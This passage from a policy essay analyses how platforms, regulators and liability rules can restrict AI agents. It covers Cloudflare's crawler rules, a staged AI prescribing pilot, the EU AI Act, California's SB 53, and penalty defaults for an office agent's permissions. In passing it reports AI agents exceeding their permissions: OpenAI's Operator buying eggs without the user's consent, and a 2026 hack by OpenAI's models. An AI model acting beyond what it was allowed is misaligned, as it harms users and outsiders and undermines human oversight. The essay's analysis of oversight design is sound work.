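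Cloudflare asked the most of operators whose crawlers collect pages for both search and AI training. Under the July plan, a site that blocked training would from September 15 also have blocked Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's main crawlers, which do both. Campbell (2026), in *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*, reported that Cloudflare hoped this would push operators to run separate crawlers. When crawlers are separate, a site can tell from a crawler's name whether it collects pages for search or for training.

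In August, Cloudflare offered these operators another way out. According to Lee, a mixed crawler can stay on a site that refuses training if its operator meets four conditions:

1. It respects a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
2. It lets site owners opt out of AI summaries.
3. It shows owners which of their pages it made available for training, and how their content performed in search.
4. It can show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

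The first two conditions concern conduct, and the last two require disclosure. Cloudflare keeps blocking crawlers that do not comply on sites whose owners refuse training (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). Site owners receive the page-by-page information, and Cloudflare publishes its tracking of the leading companies' practices.

On September 15, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation and a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the threatened block helped bring the companies to an agreement. According to Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026), Google and Apple already honored training opt-outs by then. Microsoft joined partly on the basis of a plan for Bing to start honoring the new robots.txt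 rule in early 2027.

Cloudflare's bargaining position also had a flaw, because a site that blocks Google's crawler may disappear from Google's results. The penalty would have fallen on the site owners whom the disclosure was supposed to help, and they might give in before Google did, which makes the threat less believable. The Gloucester carrier, by contrast, lost nothing when a miller who kept silent went without full cover.

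### Restrictions that loosen in stages

A restriction can also loosen as an agent gains experience, without anyone asking for a disclosure. Suppose a company's AI prescribes acne treatments in a state-run pilot. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The early restriction is expensive for the company, because a product that needs a doctor for every patient loses much of its advantage over an ordinary clinic. But each stage ends after a set number of patients, so the company can advance without disclosing anything it already knows.

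The pilot instead produces new evidence, because the AI builds a record of prescriptions while a physician is still there to catch its mistakes.

The size of each stage limits what the physician can find. Suppose the AI picks an unsuitable treatment for 1 patient in 100, and the physician recognizes every such mistake. The chance of seeing at least one is 63 percent in the first 100 patients and 99 percent in the first 500. If the AI makes a more serious mistake with 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing one in the first 500 patients is only 39 percent. The weekly check is weaker still, because a sample of 20 prescriptions has about an 18 percent chance of including one of the more common mistakes. A fault that appeared after an update could therefore go unnoticed for weeks.

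These figures assume that the physician is paying attention. Programmers grow careless as they approve more requests from coding agents, and a doctor who sees one sensible acne prescription after another might too. The state would learn more if the doctor chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, since inattention would then be unlikely to lower the measured rate of disagreement.

The reviewing physician learns that rate first, and the company can learn it from the physician. Other doctors, patients and competing developers benefit only if someone reports it to them. The state could make the schedule an information-forcing default by requiring the company to publish how often the physician disagreed with the AI, and why, before moving to the next stage.

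### The competition objection

Apple decides how hard it is for people to give rival assistants the same access as its own, Siri. Heer does not think Apple made the change to protect Siri, but worries about the effect. Apple's latest system gives Siri and Apple Intelligence access to apps unless the user excludes them, while other companies' agents have to ask. Apple's App Tracking Transparency showed how useful a platform's control over the request can be, but that control is dangerous when the platform sells a competing product.

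*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues against letting platforms decide which agents to admit. It argues that agents could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and make it easier to switch services, and that this would weaken the companies now able to block them.

For Pattison and colleagues, *delegation* means that a user entitled to use a service should normally be able to do so through an authenticated agent. They argue that the agent exercises the user's claim to access and has no separate claim of its own. They compare it to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, since blocking the relative blocks the patient's own authority. They also consider the objection that a service may forbid customers to share an account with a friend. They reply that the friend gets something he would otherwise have paid for,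 whereas an AI agent gets no private benefit from what it reads.

An agent's developer can profit from the data the agent collects or take commission from a seller it recommends, even if the agent itself wants nothing. The user can't easily rule this out, so a site has some reason to ask about the developer as well as the user.

Under the principle of *transparency*, platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a human visitor could stay anonymous, the agent should be able to show that it is authorized without naming the person it acts for. If a site secretly slows an agent down, the user may blame the agent and never think of switching sites. Amazon wanted Perplexity's agent to identify itself but never promised to let it in. A duty to disclose would at least have made Amazon publish its terms.

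*Proportional restriction* allows a platform to limit agents only in response to concrete risks, and only by the least restrictive means that works. A platform may limit agents to control server costs, prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy or reserve a few spaces for humans, but not to protect a competitive position or guard against speculative risks.

This last principle conflicts with a penalty default. Pattison and colleagues accept incidents, audits and safety tests as evidence of risk, but the developer often holds that evidence. A website that suspects an agent of placing mistaken orders can't prove it without the test results, and the developer has no reason to release them while the agent has access. A penalty default puts the burden of proof on the developer. Restricting only the risky action, such as placing orders, and lifting the restriction as soon as the developer discloses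 the evidence can partly reconcile the two. A platform that kept the agent out even after receiving the test results it demanded would violate the principle.

Site owners' reply is mainly about money. For decades they let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors. Lee and Becker argue that AI companies broke this arrangement by taking content without sending visitors back. An agent that reads a newspaper article for its user may never display the ads that paid for the article. Agents can also be expensive to serve. Pattison and colleagues report hearing from platforms that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person, but they note that scrapers collecting training data still account for most of the extra load.

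Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising is a good enough reason to block agents, because the law lets people use ad blockers. But that right doesn't oblige a site to serve people who use them, and many publishers ask such visitors to turn off their ad blockers or subscribe. Pattison and colleagues argue more convincingly that there are alternatives to advertising, including licensing deals and small payments that an agent could negotiate for each page. These might eventually pay for journalism, but a small publisher that loses its ad revenue this year can't wait for them.

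Disclosure conditions can also entrench large companies, even when the platform applies them fairly, because a search company can more easily afford a reporting system like the one Cloudflare requires than a startup can. Lee and Becker acknowledge the related problem that identification may not work for people who can't safely be identifiable.

### Which of these is a penalty default

In a penalty default in the strict sense, the informed party's disclosure is what lifts the restriction.

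| Restriction | Who bears the cost | What lifts it | Information produced, and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Full Disk Access | Developers and users | Repeated confirmation by the user | General warnings for the user, plus whatever the developer volunteers |
| Cloudflare's planned block on agents | Agent developers and their users | The site owner's choice | None required |
| Cloudflare's rule for mixed crawlers | Crawler operators, and sites that need search traffic | Disclosure, together with rules on conduct | Training and search records for site owners, some of it public |
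| Staged acne pilot (invented example) | The AI's developer | The number of patients treated | The physician's findings, for the physician and the developer |

Only Cloudflare's rule for mixed crawlers uses a restrictive default to force disclosure, and it applies to companies that collect pages, not to agents that act for a user. Cloudflare's requirement that bots verify themselves is a weaker version that does cover agents, but it mostly reveals who runs an agent and how it uses content, so a site owner still wouldn't learn how often the agent orders the wrong item.

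Apple could come closer with a fairly small change. It could let users skip most of the red buttons for an agent whose developer had filed a statement of what the agent reads and where it sends the data, if an outside auditor had confirmed the statement. Developers would then have a reason to file, since each extra click loses some customers. Apple would have to apply the same terms to Siri, or competitors would reasonably suspect that it required the clicks to slow them down.

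## Penalty defaults compared with bans, mandatory disclosure and liability

A platform such as Apple or Cloudflare can restrict only what it controls, but a legislature can also forbid an action outright, require every developer to disclose the same facts, or make someone pay for harm after it occurs.

Ayres and Gertner thought mandatory rules, which apply whatever the parties agree, were justified only if people inside or outside the contract could not adequately protect themselves.

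### Why two companies should not waive a stranger's protection

A penalty default could protect a small firm that buys the office agent without understanding it, because the firm is a party to the contract for the agent and may need only better information. Information that reaches only the firm does little for a supplier who receives the agent's mistaken orders and is not a party to that contract.

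In the earlier example, the developer and the firm let the agent send mail even after full disclosure, because the permission was worth 100 to them and outsiders bore the harm of 120. If that harm is spread across 600 suppliers, each loses 0.2. No supplier would negotiate over so little, and most don't know the agent exists.

The developer and the firm that buys its agent should not be able to waive protection that the law gives to suppliers. They can still divide the cost between themselves. For example, the firm might pay a lower price and promise to reimburse the developer for any claims. The supplier should keep the right to claim against either company. Otherwise, the developer could pass its liability to a customer with no money.

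Ayres and Gertner's test helps decide who may change a rule, but not how strict the rule should be. A law could ban the agent from sending mail, or allow this and make the companies pay for mistakes. Either rule would be mandatory if the companies could not contract out of it.

### Restrictions that nobody can waive

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main AI law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Disclosure does not lift any of the bans. Eight took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, which covers "nudification" apps, takes effect in December 2026.

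The Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. An office agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but one that only answers mail and buys supplies normally would not. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the EU postponed the oversight requirement by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, without changing its content. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the wider package of amendments more cosmetic than real.

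California's legislature passed a similar restriction, SB 947, in 2026. The bill would prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and would require a person to corroborate the system's output if the employer relied primarily on it (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). As of mid-September, the governor had not yet decided whether to sign it. The worker is usually not a party to the contract between the employer and the software company, and so is the kind of third party Ayres and Gertner had in mind.

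Mandatory restrictions produce little information, because a developer gains nothing by testing an agent for a task it can never perform. They also block reliable agents. A rule that requires human approval is less wasteful, but the person may approve without looking closely, as programmers often do with coding agents.

### Duties to disclose

The word "agent" does not appear in the EU AI Act, and Conventus Law reports that the Commission considered adding rules on agents in the 2026 amendments but decided against it. Agents still fall under Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026, and requires AI systems to tell the people they interact with that they are AI.

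The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how these obligations apply to agents. An agent that manages correspondence or makes purchases should disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. It should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorization. For an email, a label at the top is enough. The duty doesn't cover messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent, but it still applies if a clerk could have reviewed a message and didn't. It also excludes background exchanges between machines, so an order that the office agent places with a seller's software may carry no notice.

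According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But the required notice is the same for every agent. A supplier learns that software wrote the order, but not how often that software gets orders wrong.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that train the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new one and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest of these companies must also publish a safety framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes laws on the same subjects in New York and Illinois.

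SB 53 covers models, so a small company that builds an office agent on someone else's model has nothing to report. Its definition of a critical incident mostly depends on death, injury or catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's models, and that the law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, calls this gap a mistake. A penalty default shares this weakness with a flat duty to disclose, because both produce only the facts that their drafters thought to request.

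*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

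SB 53 resembles a penalty default because it requires a report by the time of release, but a company that publishes nothing can still release its model and risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The state has to notice the missing report and go to court while customers are already using the model.

### Whether anyone uses the information

Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, calls mandated disclosure perhaps "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". His example is the American mortgage, for which a federal agency carefully tested a simpler disclosure form. The form did well in the laboratory, but it is only one of at least 50 that a borrower receives when signing a real mortgage. Each lawmaker who adds a form uses up some of the borrower's attention, and none has the authority to remove the forms that others require.

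Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that better education won't solve the problems with mandated disclosure. Only about 15 percent of people who leave an investment seminar planning to change their investments do so. Disclosure also has drawbacks that lawmakers overlook. Much of the expense is the same for large and small companies, which favors the large ones. A company can also use a formally correct disclosure as a defense, because a court is less likely to strike down a harsh term that the customer received in writing.

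If the office agent's developer had filed the agent's error rates, it might tell an injured supplier that the risk was public knowledge. A law that lifts restrictions in return for disclosure should therefore state that a filing is no defense against claims by outsiders.

The rest of the critique depends on who reads the disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider trace the failure to the hope that unsophisticated people will make thoughtful decisions once they have the information. In *TMI?* (2015), Bubb accepts their criticism of disclosures meant to improve such decisions, but rejects a general presumption against disclosure and would test each kind separately. A reply in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a series of essays on their book, observes that government relies on information that the law compels people to supply, such as tax returns and the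 reports that large banks send the Federal Reserve.

A regulator has staff who are paid to read filings, and it can hire people who understand the tests, but it can still receive too much information. In the same series, Troy Paredes, a former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, complains of repetition and useless detail in company filings, which professional investors read. If an official needed two days to check the tests behind one agent, 1,000 filings a year would occupy about nine officials full time. A short form with fixed fields would reduce the work, as would checking only a random sample.

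Insurers have money at stake and can charge more to cover a risky agent. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that expert readers need a mandate, since such readers can get the information anyway. An insurer can refuse to quote a price without test results, but this works only if the developer wants insurance. A law could create that demand by withholding an agent's permission to send mail until its developer is insured. The insurer would then receive the disclosure, but other people would learn little more than that the agent was covered.

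The critique applies most strongly to the earlier draft rule's one-page summary for the deployer, which a busy manager may sign without reading, like a mortgage form. Simple grades sometimes work better. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to improve. A single grade for misdirected mail might work similarly, although it wouldn't cover the agent's other faults.

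### Liability after harm

Liability requires the least knowledge in advance because a court examines a single case after the harm has happened. It can work well when the victim knows what went wrong. ARI describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer in 2022 that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline refused to pay, but a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for the chatbot's statement.

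Many claims against agents would be harder to win. According to ARI, American courts typically treat software as a service, which keeps it outside the stricter rules for defective products. Victims therefore usually have to prove carelessness, and an agent can cause harm even when its developer took reasonable care. For this reason ARI also considers a no-fault compensation fund, which would pay victims quickly without having to establish who was to blame. The fund would help an injured supplier, but it would give the developer no reason to improve the agent unless the developer's contributions depended on the agent's record.

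The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, is due to apply from December 9, 2026. Under it, a court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to. This is an information-forcing rule, because the company can avoid the presumption by disclosing. But only individuals can claim under the directive, and mainly for injury, damaged property or lost data, so a supplier that ships goods on a mistaken order would have to rely on other law.

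Kierans and colleagues want to combine liability with safety records that developers show to an independent auditor. Without such records, a victim may be unable to tell whether the developer or the deployer was at fault. They also warn that companies can keep formal records while ignoring uncomfortable facts, as Japan's nuclear industry did before the Fukushima disaster. They cite a 1932 American case in which the court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse a missing safety test by showing that its competitors had also skipped it.

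### What each instrument requires

| Instrument | Information it yields | Who pays | What the regulator must know first | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory restriction | Very little | Developers and customers who lose a useful function | Which actions are too dangerous for almost any agent | Blocks good agents, or turns approval into a formality |
| Flat duty to disclose | The same facts from every developer that obeys | All developers, and their customers through higher prices | Which facts matter and who will use them | Nobody reads the disclosure, or a silent developer keeps operating |
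| Liability | Evidence about harms that lead to a claim | The company if the claim succeeds, and the victim if not | Little | Victims don't sue, can't prove their case or can't collect |
| Penalty default | Facts from developers that want the permission | Developers that file, and customers of those that don't | Which permission developers want and which facts to request | Developers evade the rule or file false reports |

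Disclosure can be the cheapest of these instruments, but it isn't free. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that complying with the high-risk rules will cost €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain systems. That estimate covers much more than disclosure, but even a fraction of it would be a serious expense for a ten-person company.

### The range where a penalty default helps

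The next example, with invented numbers, shows when a penalty default does better than a ban or no restriction. Suppose 100 developers want a permission that is worth 100 to each developer and its customers. Eighty have safer agents, whose mistakes cost outsiders 20 per agent. The other 20 have riskier agents, whose mistakes cost outsiders H per agent. A filing costs 15, and victims almost never sue.

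Under the penalty default, all 80 safer developers file reports. Of the riskier developers, 18 stay restricted because an honest report would drive away too many customers, and two get the permission by filing false ones.

| Rule | Total benefit, after harm to outsiders |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 8,400 − 20H |
| Ban | 0 |
| Penalty default | 5,370 − 2H |

The penalty default is best when H is between about 170 and 2,685. Below that range, filing costs and the lost use of the 18 restricted agents together exceed the harm that the rule prevents. Above it, the two agents that avoid restriction through false reports do so much damage that a ban is better, even though a ban also stops the 80 safer agents. Better verification would raise the upper limit because fewer false reports would succeed.

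Liability narrows the range of H in which the penalty default is useful. If victims could recover 40 percent of their losses without any filing, the riskier developers would hold back on their own once H passed 250, because they would owe more than the permission is worth. The safer agents could then work without the expense of filing, so the penalty default would be useful only when H is between about 170 and 250. It therefore adds most where total harm is substantial but too scattered or too hard to trace for victims to sue.

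Requiring every developer to disclose could achieve the same result if they all obeyed. But a riskier developer would gain 100 by ignoring the requirement, so with a 10 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 1,000 to deter it. A penalty default also needs a deterrent against evasion, but a software block makes evasion harder, and anyone can check a public register to see whether an agent is allowed to send mail.

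### The office agent's permissions

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that AI laws work better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the party best placed to prevent it. For the office agent, the harm and the best-placed party vary by permission.

| Permission | Main instrument | Who can lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Sending email to outsiders | Penalty default | The developer, by filing |
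| Small purchases | Liability, with a spending limit | The firm |
| Large payments from the firm's own money | Human approval by default | The firm, in writing |
| Large payments from other people's money | Mandatory human approval | Nobody |
| Seriously harmful actions that cannot be undone | Mandatory human approval | Nobody |

Sending email is a middle case that suits a penalty default. Few victims of mistakes will sue, because most mistakes do little damage and someone whose confidential file goes to the wrong company may never find out. A ban would remove much of the agent's value. Developers can measure the error rate, and nearly all of them want the permission, so they have reason to disclose the rate to get it. Labeling emails as AI-sent should remain mandatory for every agent, because the label costs almost nothing and the fact to disclose is always the same.

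Disclosure alone would still let a firm accept risks on behalf of strangers. To address this, the regulator could use the filed error rate to charge the developer for the expected harm. If an agent misdirects 6 emails in 10,000 and sends a million a year, it makes about 600 mistakes. At an average harm of $5 each, the developer would owe $3,000 a year. This charge would cover harm that no victim sues over, but the developer would also gain more by understating the rate.

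*Small purchases* need lighter rules. In February 2025, as ARI recounts, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission. A buyer can spot such a mistake on a bank statement and ask for a refund, and a spending limit caps the loss. The limit should cover all of a firm's agents together, or the firm could exceed it by installing a second one. The agents' orders should also bind the firm, so that sellers don't bear the cost of mistakes. Errors on this scale don't justify expensive tests, but the developer should have to disclose any commissions before the agent can buy anything, since the buyer can't see them on a statement.

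The right rule for *large payments* depends on whose money the agent is spending. A company that risks its own money can demand test results before it gives up human approval, and has a strong incentive to read them. A penalty default would add little, partly because so many firms want a person to approve large payments anyway. But a law firm also holds money for clients, who have not agreed to let software move it. The law firm and the developer should not be able to waive human approval for those payments, however much the developer has disclosed.

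Read literally, *actions that cannot be undone* would include sending any email. The category should cover only actions whose harm money can't easily repair, such as deleting the sole copy of a patient's records. Compensation won't restore the records, even if such errors are rare. The list should also be short, because people who have to approve many requests stop reading them. A developer could take some actions off the list by making them reversible. For example, if the agent moved deleted files to an archive for 30 days, a person would need to approve only the final erasure.
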